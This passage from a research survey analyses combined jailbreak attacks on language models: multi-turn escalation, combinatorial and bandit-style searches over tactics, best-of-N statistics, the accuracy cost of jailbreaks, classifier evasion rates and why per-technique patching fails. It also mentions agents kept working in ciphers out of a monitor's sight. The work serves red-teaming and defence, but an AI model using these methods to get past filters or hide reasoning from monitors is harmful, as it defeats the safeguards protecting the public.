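Russinovich and colleagues point out that input filters can block many known single-message jailbreaks because the harmful content appears in the text. In a Crescendo attack, a filter that checks one message at a time has much less evidence of harm. A request to make "it" more detailed is harmless or dangerous depending on what "it" refers to, and that information is in an earlier answer. Splitting a request has the same effect, because no single part contains enough to justify blocking it. Lists of invented exchanges are in principle easier for such a filter to detect, since all the evidence arrives in one message.

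An output filter may still block the answer, as happened with two of Gemini's answers, unless the attacker has also gotten the model to disguise the answer or give it in harmless-looking pieces.

A filter that reads the whole conversation can identify what "it" refers to, combine pieces of a request spread across messages, and detect a steady movement towards a forbidden subject. An exchange classifier, which reads a request with its answer, can do some of this. But reading the whole conversation is not enough, since the target model does so too and Crescendo still works. A separate classifier may do better because it only has to judge the conversation, not continue it, but its developers would need to train it on conversations whose individual messages look harmless.

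Choosing when to block is also difficult, because a history student and an attacker may begin with the same questions. A filter that blocks early will block the student too, while one that blocks later may let through some material that helps the attacker. Rereading the whole conversation at each turn also takes more computation than checking only the new turn. Over ten turns of equal length, it means processing 55 turns' worth of text instead of ten, unless the system can reuse its earlier work.

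Ending a conversation when a defence detects harm helps only if the detection comes before the attack succeeds. CYGNET's chat interface ends conversations this way, but its API let the human attackers continue. They succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests before the chat interface would have stopped them, and on only 17 more after that point.

The filter also has to read any turns that were deleted from the conversation. When Crescendo's program deletes a refused question, the remaining conversation shows no sign of the refusal. A provider that keeps the deleted attempts can still examine them, and a series of refused and reworded questions may be more suspicious than anything left in the conversation.

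## How many combinations exist and how they are searched

Even a short list of techniques yields many combinations, whether an attacker puts them into one message or spreads them over a conversation. Nobody can test every combination unless the list of techniques is very short, so attackers and researchers either sample combinations at random or use a program to search for promising ones.

### Counting the combinations

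Suppose an attacker has *k* techniques and applies *L* of them in sequence, using none of them twice. There are *k* choices for the first step, *k* − 1 for the second, and so on, so the number of possible sequences is

k × (k − 1) × … × (k − L + 1).

Bugnot and colleagues had twelve rewriting steps and could test all 132 ordered pairs. Huang had 20 encodings and similar transformations.

| Techniques | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples | Sequences of four |
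|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 132 | 1,320 | 11,880 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 | 116,280 |

Huang's test set had 320 harmful requests. Trying every triple on every request would have taken about 2.2 million queries.

If the techniques are instructions placed side by side, their order may not matter. In that case, k techniques form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 13,000 tactics give about 84 million pairs for a single harmful request. Attackers do have lists this long. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 13,311 tactics from the WildJailbreak collection. It reports over 8 trillion possible instructions because it counts each pair in both orders and multiplies by 50,000 harmful requests.

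The number of possible combinations depends on what counts as a separate tactic. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the project that produced WildJailbreak, extracted 105,438 tactics from chat logs. Many were the same idea in different words, and grouping them by definition left 5,688 clusters, which form about 16 million pairs. Zymet and colleagues sorted the tactics that had worked against a Llama 3 model into nine families, which form only 36 pairs.

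### Why far fewer are useful

Some sequences are incompatible. For example, Huang requires document formats to come last. If that rule covers his three formats (Python, JSON and LaTeX), it reduces the 6,840 triples to 17 × 16 × 18 = 4,896.

Other sequences are redundant. Three of Huang's transformations reverse the whole text, the letters within each word, and the order of the words. Applying them in that order turns "tea at four" into "ruof ta aet", then "four at tea", and then "tea at four" again. Any other order also restores the original, so six of the triples leave the text unchanged. Two of his ciphers shift each letter along the alphabet, one by 3 places and the other by 13. Using both is the same as using one cipher with a shift of 16.

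Many of the remaining sequences produce text that the target model cannot read, or lose one of their techniques. In Bugnot and colleagues' tests, only 5% to 14% of the ordered pairs kept both techniques and outperformed the better of the two.

### When a low success rate is enough

An attacker who picks combinations at random can succeed even if most of them fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 7%, that chance is about 52% after 10 attempts, 84% after 25 and 95% after 42. The total number of combinations does not affect these figures, as long as there are enough for the attacker to keep trying new ones.

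Huang's experiment comes close to these numbers. For each request, a program tried up to 25 random sequences of transformations, and the request counted as broken if any sequence produced a harmful answer.

The attack succeeded on 83.8% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88.1% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus, all leading models in 2024. Working backwards from these results with the formula gives a success rate of 7% to 9% per attempt, which fits Huang's report that a single random sequence did poorly.

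GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and its mistakes may have inflated the totals because any-of-n scoring gives a judge many chances to accept a failed answer. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, 25 failed attempts will produce at least one false success for 22% of requests.

Huang also tried each of the 20 transformations alone and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. This ensemble did much better than the best single transformation on every model, and about as well as the 25 random sequences. He infers that a random sequence is on average about as effective as a single transformation. On this evidence, combining encodings gave the attacker more attempts without making each one more likely to succeed, since there are only 20 single transformations but thousands of sequences. Huang suggests that attackers could make thousands of attempts, but he stopped at 25.

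Variety also helps against newer targets, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) compares 16 ways of rewriting a request and reports that the best one broke 54.0% of the cases, while the 16 together broke 72.6%, though trying them all takes more queries. No method was best against every model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the average rate, the best rate and the combined coverage for this kind of attack, since any one of them alone could mislead.

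A formula from Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, explains why variety helps even when no variant is better than average. If an attacker draws *N* random variants of a prompt and requests *M* answers to each, the chance of success on one request is

1 − [average of (1 − p)ᴹ over the variants]ᴺ,

where *p* is the success probability of a particular variant. Suppose half of the variants never work and the other half work 20% of the time. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen variant succeed 45% of the time, because the attacker may be stuck with a useless one. Ten attempts with a fresh variant each time succeed 65% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 10% in both cases.

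### Why attempts are not independent

Requests vary widely in difficulty, but the simple formula assumes they are all equally hard. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest data. Its attack scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and adds small typing errors, and retries with new random changes until the model complies. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and checked apparent successes by hand. The table compares their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the formula's predictions if every request had the same *p*, chosen to match the result at 100 attempts.

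| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Prediction with one *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 500 | 56.6% | 93.0% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | nearly 100% |

The easy requests fall early, and the later attempts go into the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the formula describes each request in these data well. It is the average over requests that behaves differently. For most of the models, the average roughly follows a power law:

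−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. Hughes and colleagues used this curve to predict text results at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli disputes that the power law is exact. In his model and his tests on five small open models, the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so a forecast far beyond the data could go wrong. Most of those tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an attacker with only a chat window cannot do.

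Attempts can also be too similar to count as independent. If a model ignores role-play, for example, every combination that relies on role-play is weakened. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found an extreme case in their own work. They sent each request 100 times in the same code-like encoding to a model set to choose its words without randomness, so the hundred attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. They then increased the randomness and reran the whole experiment.

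Even then, the attempts were far from independent. The target models in this experiment had a defence called SAGE, which tells the model to assess a request before answering it.

| Target model | Success per attempt | Prediction for 100 attempts | Measured over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.69% | 99% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.77% | 83% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22% | 20% | 15% |

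On Qwen, most of the successes must have come from a small group of requests.

The researchers describe the measured rates as 9 to 68 times the sum of the rates for the encoding alone and the repeated search alone. But their figure for the encoding alone is for a single use, so much of the increase comes from using it 100 times. Comparing the methods over the same number of attempts is more informative. In 100 attempts on Llama, random changes to the letters broke 3% of requests, while the encoding broke 67%, so repetition helped much more with the encoding. Many of the answers were also of limited use, and the 67 successes fell to 24 when the judge required specific, practical information.

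### Adding a prefix to Best-of-N

Hughes and colleagues tested whether adding a second technique could reduce the number of attempts needed. They placed a fixed prefix before every request and applied the random changes to both the prefix and the request. For Claude, the prefix contained 100 invented exchanges, as in many-shot jailbreaking. For the other models, an attacker model wrote a prefix and refined it until it worked on several requests at once.

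The table gives success rates after 6,000 attempts. The last column gives the number of attempts the combination needed to match the plain attack's final rate.

| Target model | Best-of-N alone | With prefix | Attempts needed with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |

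The success rates rose by 11 to 36 points, and the number of attempts fell by a factor of 17 to 85. Both figures reflect the same improvement. When the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is small, the number of attempts needed for a given overall chance of success is roughly proportional to 1/*p*, so doubling *p* halves the attempts. A technique that raises a very low success rate by a small amount can therefore save thousands of queries.

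On Claude, the prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests, with one attempt per request. Hughes and colleagues do not report how it would have done over 6,000 attempts without the random changes, so the size of the synergy is uncertain. In a separate test on plain requests with 500 attempts, adding the random changes made the attack 3.5 to 22 times as successful as repetition alone on three of the models.

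The savings in money or computation would be smaller than the savings in attempts, because a prompt with 100 invented exchanges is much longer than a plain request and the model has to process it on every attempt. Finding a prefix also takes queries, although the attacker can reuse the prefix for many requests.

Best-of-N usually didn't find a dependable jailbreak either. When the researchers resent successful text prompts at the original randomness setting, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average.

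### Mixing collected tactics at random

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes WildTeaming, a method that collects jailbreak tactics from ordinary users' prompts. The researchers selected 16,854 harmful prompts from public chat logs and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each. The average prompt contained about six tactics, although nobody had asked these users to attempt a jailbreak.

To attack a model, the program picks a few tactics at random and has another language model rewrite the request with them. Two filters discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful, and the program tries again. On one small model, Vicuna, the filters did not change the success rate of 95.1% but reduced the average number of queries from 3.64 to 2.46.

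WildTeaming, which mixes techniques at random, was about as successful as PAIR, which repeatedly revises one prompt. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of requests and PAIR on 78.6%. The difference was larger when the researchers looked for several distinct attacks on the same request. They measured how often each method found at least one, two, three, four or five distinct successes in 30 attempts, and averaged the five rates. WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. AutoDAN, which uses genetic algorithms, scored about 20% on smaller models, which is what a method would score if it always found exactly one distinct success per request.

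This kind of variety is more valuable to a developer looking for weaknesses than to an attacker, who needs only one success. The mixing was only partly random, because by default the program kept one tactic, concerning a leading sentence, in every attack. Without that tactic, the average number of queries on Vicuna rose from 2.46 to 3.42.

### Searches that learn from earlier attempts

A random search doesn't use the results of earlier attempts, but several newer methods use them to choose what to try next. Many of these methods borrow from the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must choose between machines with unknown payouts. A player who uses only the best machine so far may miss a better one, but constantly trying new machines wastes money.

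*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for attacks, in which each technique is a building block that changes text and an attack is a short program that chains several blocks. A language model reads 15 example programs and proposes 20 new ones. The system tests each new program on five harmful requests and adds programs that beat the average to the pool of examples. A bandit method then favours examples with high success rates and experiments less as the search goes on.

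The team compared the resulting attacks with 22 published ones on 50 requests. The middle column below follows from the margins they report.

| Target model | Best published attack | Best attack found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 90% |

The new attacks had the advantage of a search against these same models, and the published ones did not. The scores are also uncertain because the judge, GPT-4, agreed with the human consensus on only 78% of a sample of answers. Chance affected the results of the search even more. An attack that works on 20% of requests will succeed on at least two out of five about 26% of the time, and so appear to have a success rate of at least 40%. The team counted 2,656 attacks with a success rate that high, but many of them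 probably reached it by chance.

Doumbouya and colleagues also found that attacks with more building blocks generally succeeded more often, which they see as evidence that combining techniques makes attacks stronger. But the search did not assign the number of blocks at random. It used successful attacks as examples for later ones, so if attacks also gained blocks over time, success would have risen with the number of blocks even if the extra blocks did nothing.

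Zymet and colleagues' method chooses existing techniques from the WildJailbreak collection. At each step, the program draws 500 random candidates, each a harmful request with one or more tactics. A small neural network estimates how likely each candidate is to succeed, and an attacker model turns the chosen one into a prompt. The network then learns from the result. The researchers tested a cautious version, which explored widely, and an aggressive one, which concentrated on what had worked. They compared both with WildTeaming's random mixing. Each success rate covers 10,000 attempts.

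| Target model | Random mixing | Cautious search | Aggressive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from choosing easier requests, because the program selected the request as well as the tactic. Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive search succeeded 4,500 times but on only 1,052 different requests, while random mixing succeeded 876 times on 864 different requests. The researchers note that the aggressive search narrowed its choice of requests much more than its choice of tactics.

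These experiments also used just one tactic per prompt. When the researchers gave the attacker model three tactics, random mixing succeeded 25.0% of the time on Mistral and 17.7% on Llama 3.3, almost the same as with one. However, the attacker model may not have used all three in every prompt.

In a separate test on HarmBench, the requests were fixed and the trained program chose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per request, it succeeded on 100% of them against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 97.6% and 67.2%, figures that Zymet and colleagues took from an earlier paper. They do not report how often random mixing succeeds with the same 150 attempts. That comparison is essential because a method that works 8.8% of the time could succeed on nearly every request in 150 tries if the attempts were independent. The HarmBench result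 therefore does not show that learned selection was necessary.

*MAJIC*, by Qi, Shao and colleagues (AAAI 2026), makes that comparison. Their system draws on five kinds of disguise: hypothetical settings, altered language, role-play, reversed meaning and literary forms. When one disguise fails, an attacker model rewrites the prompt using another. A table of probabilities determines which disguise is likely to come next.

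The researchers first filled in this table by attacking a small model on their own computers. For each pair of disguises, they measured

(successes of disguise *j* after *i* failed) / (failures of disguise *i*).

Higher values make *j* a more likely choice after *i*, and the system adjusts the probabilities during the real attack. The sequence is a Markov chain because each choice depends only on the disguise that has just failed. This keeps the search manageable because the system has to learn only about pairs of disguises, however long the sequence becomes.

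On GPT-4o, with the same pool of disguises, the methods of choosing performed as follows.

| How the next disguise is chosen | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.2% | 33.4 |
| In a fixed order | 68.5% | 31.6 |
| By the learned probabilities | 95.7% | 13.1 |

This is better evidence for learned selection than the higher success rate with more queries, which Qi and colleagues also report. Their attack succeeded on 12.25% of requests with one query and 95.75% with up to 40, but 40 independent attempts at the single-query rate would have done at least as well. The system also outperformed six existing attacks on all five target models. Its success rate was lowest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 41.2%, but no competing attack exceeded 4% on that model.

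A search that keeps only winning combinations can lose useful parts of the failed ones. *RedDarwin* (2026) describes a search that merges two attacks into one procedure instead of running them in sequence. One of its 15 merged attacks did no better than the stronger of the two attacks it combined, so the search discarded it. But the discarded attack's way of representing the request reappeared in two later attacks, one of which succeeded in every development test.

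All these searches send many harmful requests, which makes them easy to notice on a commercial service. Doumbouya and colleagues' system could use 100 queries in each round, and it needed more than 60 rounds before its best 20 attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet averaged a success rate over 80%. Anthropic noticed the activity and added filters to the team's account. The 44% and 82% for the two Claude models were measured after that change, and the researchers warn against comparing them with the results for other models.

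An attacker could avoid this attention by searching on a downloadable model first, if the results carry over, but the evidence on that is mixed. Most of Doumbouya and colleagues' best attacks were much less effective on other models, although they transferred well to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Zymet and colleagues had more success transferring the program that chooses the tactics. After training on Mistral alone, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of its attempts on Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random mixing and 45.0% after training on Llama itself.

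## What stacking costs in the quality of the answer

The searches in the previous section stopped when a judge accepted an answer, but an accepted answer can still be wrong. Stacking techniques may make errors more likely, because the model might have to decode the request, play a character and follow formatting rules while it works out the answer. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy or usefulness the jailbreak tax.

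A model that misreads one word of an encoded request may answer a different question. Rules about the form of the answer can also interfere with reasoning, because models usually do better on hard problems when they can write out the steps. Guo and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. Small errors also add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step this falls to about 60%.

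### Successes with nothing in them

One published attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded on GPT-4 43% of the time. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the team behind the StrongREJECT score to reproduce it. The paper that introduced the attack had printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make an explosive. The team got an answer that began similarly, but the rest was generic advice, such as to plan first and gather materials, and would have been almost useless.

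Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and tested this in two further experiments with their 37 jailbreaks. In the first, they sent harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained to have no safety restrictions. An ordinary model may answer such requests poorly because of its safety training as well as a lack of ability, but with Dolphin only ability could vary. In the second, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with the jailbreaks applied.

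Most of the jailbreaks lowered the quality of Dolphin's answers, and nearly all lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Bowen and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 75% of the MMLU questions correctly without a jailbreak and fewer than 15% with any of the Base64 variants. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

The 37 jailbreaks included the three numbered combinations that Wei and colleagues built around Base64. Base64 alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at least 60 of its 75 points, so the other components could not lower it much further.

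In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. This may be partly because the researchers measured refusals by matching phrases, so a jailbreak that the model could not read would look very good at preventing refusals and very bad for quality.

Two exceptions were PAIR and a method that has an attacker model use persuasion, which both got specific and convincing answers from GPT-4o. The best of the other jailbreaks averaged only 0.37 out of 1 on the StrongREJECT score, and many that had reportedly succeeded nearly 100% of the time scored below 0.2.

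### Questions with known answers

Checking whether a weapons recipe is correct takes rare expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions that had known answers. For Llama models, they either forbade the topic in the system prompt or fine-tuned the model to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's ordinary refusals. The strange wording might itself make the problems harder, so they compared the results with those for versions about unicorns and magic potions.

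They define the tax as

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B,

where *B* is the accuracy of the original model and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. In an invented example, a model normally gets 80% of questions right. A jailbreak gets it to answer 90% of them, and half of those answers are correct. The tax is (80 − 50) / 80 = 37.5%. A researcher who counted every answer as a success would report a success rate of 90%, although the attacker got correct answers to only 45% of the questions and may be unable to tell which ones they are.

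The loss of accuracy varied widely between the eight jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tested. The largest loss on maths was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, but PAIR removed up to 91% of that accuracy, so that the model solved only about 8% of the problems. A prompt full of invented exchanges reduced accuracy only slightly. Countermanding the system prompt did not reduce it at all, so the instruction to refuse had not itself damaged the model's ability.

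On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the related attack TAP got an answer in more than 99% of cases, while accuracy under the jailbreaks tested fell by up to 26%. Across the experiments, a jailbreak's success rate was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy.

Such an error can escape notice. In one example, a model correctly calculated that one worker would earn 20 kilograms more cargo than another. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs and added a jailbreak with 100 invented exchanges, the model explained its working in detail but wrongly answered 7 kilograms.

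PAIR did very well on the StrongREJECT score and very badly here, but the two studies measured different things. StrongREJECT scores open-ended answers, which can be specific and convincing without being right, whereas the maths problems here need exact answers. PAIR also rewrites the question, and a maths problem can become unsolvable if one number is lost. To prevent this, the researchers told the attacker model in TAP and in a second version of PAIR to change only the text around the question. TAP still reduced Llama's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%, so lost information is probably not the whole explanation.

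Few of these eight attacks were deliberate combinations, but Cunningham and colleagues measured two that were. Each split the request into pieces within a longer text and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the researchers warned that the difference between the attacks suggests attackers can find combinations that preserve more of the model's ability.

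### The tax on newer models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the largest test so far. They tried the 28 jailbreaks described earlier, most of which combine several mechanisms, on five Claude models. The questions were harmless and came from GPQA Diamond and four biology benchmarks: WMDP Bio (mainly factual knowledge), VCT (virology), ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) and CloningScenarios (long problems about DNA cloning).

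An attacker would adjust the wording to get the best answers, so the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question. In one, they told the model to decode everything before reasoning. They kept the most accurate version for each jailbreak and for the baseline without a jailbreak. They ran Opus 4.6 again with maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before answering.

The table averages their results over the five benchmarks. The researchers report the losses in the first and last rows, and the others can be calculated from their published accuracies.

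| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Mean accuracy with a jailbreak | Percentage points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

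The last two columns measure different things. Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 points out of 61.2, or about a third of the accuracy it had. (The relative loss is an average of five separate percentages, so it can differ slightly from what the other columns would give.)

Both losses shrank as the models improved, but an attacker would care more about the remaining accuracy, which nearly doubled from 40.8% to 76.5%. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was more accurate on average with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 was without one. The same loss of accuracy is therefore less reassuring in a stronger model.

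Two thirds of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking came from CloningScenarios, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The relative loss on the other four benchmarks averaged 3.5%. The size of the CloningScenarios drop is uncertain because the published accuracies are consistent with a set of 33 problems, where one question changes accuracy by about three percentage points. The trend is also harder to interpret because only Opus 4.6 used maximum thinking, so the last row reflects both a better model and more time to reason.

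Much of the improvement came from better decoding. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models, decoding the question correlated strongly (0.793) with answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play and prompt injection, the performance loss had fallen below 10% by Sonnet 4. Base64 had sharply lowered GPT-4o's MMLU score two years earlier, but it barely reduced the performance of the strongest Claude models.

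Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement. In their tests, the tax was about as high on the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on the one with 8 billion. The type of attack may explain the difference. The jailbreaks in the Claude study put the question into a fixed template or a cipher, so a sufficiently capable model can recover it exactly. If an attacker model drops a detail while rewriting the question, no target model can recover it. The choice of models may also matter, since the Llama models belonged to a single generation and none had the extended reasoning that helped Opus 4.6. No study has run both sets of attacks on the same models, so neither explanation has been tested.

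The Claude study covers only one model family, and its authors work for the company that makes it. The study also uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. A model that partly recognises a harmful request might answer it more vaguely than a harmless question in the same disguise, in which case the true loss of quality would be higher than the study measured.

### Harder questions and longer prompts

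Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy more on questions that require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ranked five benchmarks by how much reasoning before answering improved the models' accuracy without a jailbreak. The gain was about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The average relative loss from jailbreaks was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers suspect that handling the jailbreak competes with reasoning for the same capacity, which resembles the overload account of why jailbreaks work. They did not test this, and they call the pattern suggestive because five benchmarks are few and differ in other ways. Nikolić and colleagues, however, found no consistent increase in the loss as maths problems got harder.

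The number of tokens that a jailbreak added to the prompt was the strongest predictor of the relative loss, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The correlation held separately among jailbreaks with ciphers (0.59) and without them (0.72). How unusual the text was to a model did not predict the loss.

The number of tokens an attack adds is a poor measure of how many techniques it combines, so this result does not prove that each added technique makes the answer worse. A single cipher that replaces every letter with a word can add more text than a persona, a format rule and a false pretext together. Length alone cannot be the cause either, since the long prompts of invented exchanges in the Llama tests lowered answer quality only slightly.

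Nobody has yet directly tested how stacking affects accuracy by giving a model the same questions with one component, then two, then three. Comparing the 28 jailbreaks cannot replace this test because they differ in too many ways besides the number of components.

Jailbreaks reduced performance most when the model had to act as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools and delegating parts of it to other copies of itself. Zhu and colleagues tested nine of the jailbreaks on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help without refusing. The model's average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%, and the jailbreaks reduced it by an average of 40% in relative terms. A letter-shifting cipher reduced the score by only 1.7%, while Morse code reduced it by 60.7%. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the same model had lost between 8% and 15%.

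These results are preliminary. Without further instruction, the agent decoded the instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor could read, so the researchers told it to keep using the cipher and pass it on to its helpers. It complied in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A better-designed attack might reduce answer quality less, and an agent that used the cipher throughout might do worse.

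### Getting past the filter with a useful answer

Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, whether they reduced answer quality a lot or a little. The average loss of 7.7% was therefore measured mostly on attacks that would fail on the protected service.

Some elaborate ciphers passed in 52% to 92% of attempts, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. One combination of a persona and prompt injection, with no cipher, passed 84% of the time on two of the three protected models and reduced accuracy by only 10% to 14%.

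Multiplying the pass rate by the share of accuracy kept roughly estimates the attacker's gain. A cipher that passes 92% of the time and keeps two thirds of the accuracy would yield about 61% as many correct answers as an unprotected model. The persona and injection would yield 72% to 76%. These estimates assume that the accuracy loss on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones and is the same for the exchanges that pass.

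The second assumption is doubtful because Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier did not block. A refusal or a garbled answer contains little to block, so some ciphers may have passed partly because the model produced nothing useful. The true yield could then be well below 61%.

The trade-off did not apply to the machine-optimised attack that evaded the classifier most often, which lost almost no accuracy on the question-and-answer benchmarks. The researchers conclude that a developer's safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse.

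## Why patching one technique at a time leaves combinations open

Developers cannot count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less useful, so they have to block the attacks. A common method is to patch each technique, which means collecting examples that work and training the model to refuse similar prompts, or a filter to block them. The main objection to patching is that attackers can combine techniques in more ways than developers can patch.

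### The coverage argument

Wei and colleagues suggest that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against, because there can be so many of them. If a developer trains against examples from each of twelve technique families, the training covers twelve kinds of prompt. An attacker can mix those families into 132 ordered pairs, plus longer combinations, and a mixed prompt need not resemble the training examples for any of its components. The developer can therefore patch every known family and still leave most of the possible attacks uncovered.

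The argument that patching one technique at a time leaves combinations open depends on the assumption that a defence that has learned to stop a technique on its own often fails when the technique appears with others. Without this assumption, the number of combinations does not matter, because a filter that recognises a persona wherever it occurs covers every combination that contains one with a single patch.

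Suppose a patch for role-play misses 5% of role-play attacks and a patch for encoding misses 5% of encoded attacks. If the patches work independently and neither technique weakens the other's patch, an encoded role-play gets past both only 0.25% of the time, so combining the techniques makes the attack easier to stop. But if the encoding hides the persona, the role-play patch might miss 90% of the combined attacks. The encoding patch, trained on short encoded questions, might miss 60% of encoded stories. Then 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of the combined attacks get through.

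The assumption is most plausible when one technique hides another. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Such a filter could not recognise an encoded persona either. Instructions placed side by side stay readable, so a patch is more likely to catch one of them. Even then, the patch may suffer from mismatched generalisation, like any other safety training. If every role-play example in the training data had the same style, the model may have learned to refuse that style rather than role-play attacks in general.

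### Claude v1.3 and role-play

Wei and colleagues tested an early case of a patched technique. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and tried four popular role-play prompts on it. Three failed on all 32 requests, although two of those three worked on more than half of the requests with GPT-4.

The researchers write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, but in their results the fourth prompt succeeded on 3 requests (9%). It combines a persona called "Developer Mode" with an instruction to rant about the request and then continue from a set phrase, which is a form of prefix injection. A Developer Mode prompt without the rant never worked on Claude, and neither did prefix injection by itself. Adding prefix injection may therefore have helped the patched role-play technique succeed, but a difference of three requests could easily be chance.

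Claude was highly vulnerable to other attacks. At least one of the 28 attacks the researchers counted succeeded on each of the 32 requests. At least one of two combinations built around Base64 succeeded on 99% of the 317 further requests.

Wei and colleagues conclude that targeted training is insufficient. Their results support that conclusion but do not test the assumption behind the coverage argument, because neither of the two Base64 combinations contained role-play. Encoding one of the failed role-play prompts would have tested it, but the researchers did not do this. Some single techniques also worked fairly often, such as hiding the request among harmless writing tasks (47%). A patch for role-play would have left those open even if nobody had ever combined two techniques.

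After the patch, Claude also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when the researchers put it inside the role-play prompts. Apparently it had learned to reject this kind of role-play whatever the request. That breadth should help against combinations, since a model that refuses any prompt with a persona will do so whether or not the prompt also contains a format rule. But many people use role-play for harmless purposes, and a patch broad enough to block it in every combination will make the model refuse some of them too.

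### Hybrid attacks on two defences

In *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025), Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues compared single techniques with combinations against the same defences. They built two hybrids. One adds a machine-optimised string, found with GCG, to prompts that PAIR has rewritten. The other adds such a string to WordGame, an attack that masks the sensitive words in a request and gives the model hints for guessing them. They tested the attacks on Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using requests drawn from the 850 in SorryBench.

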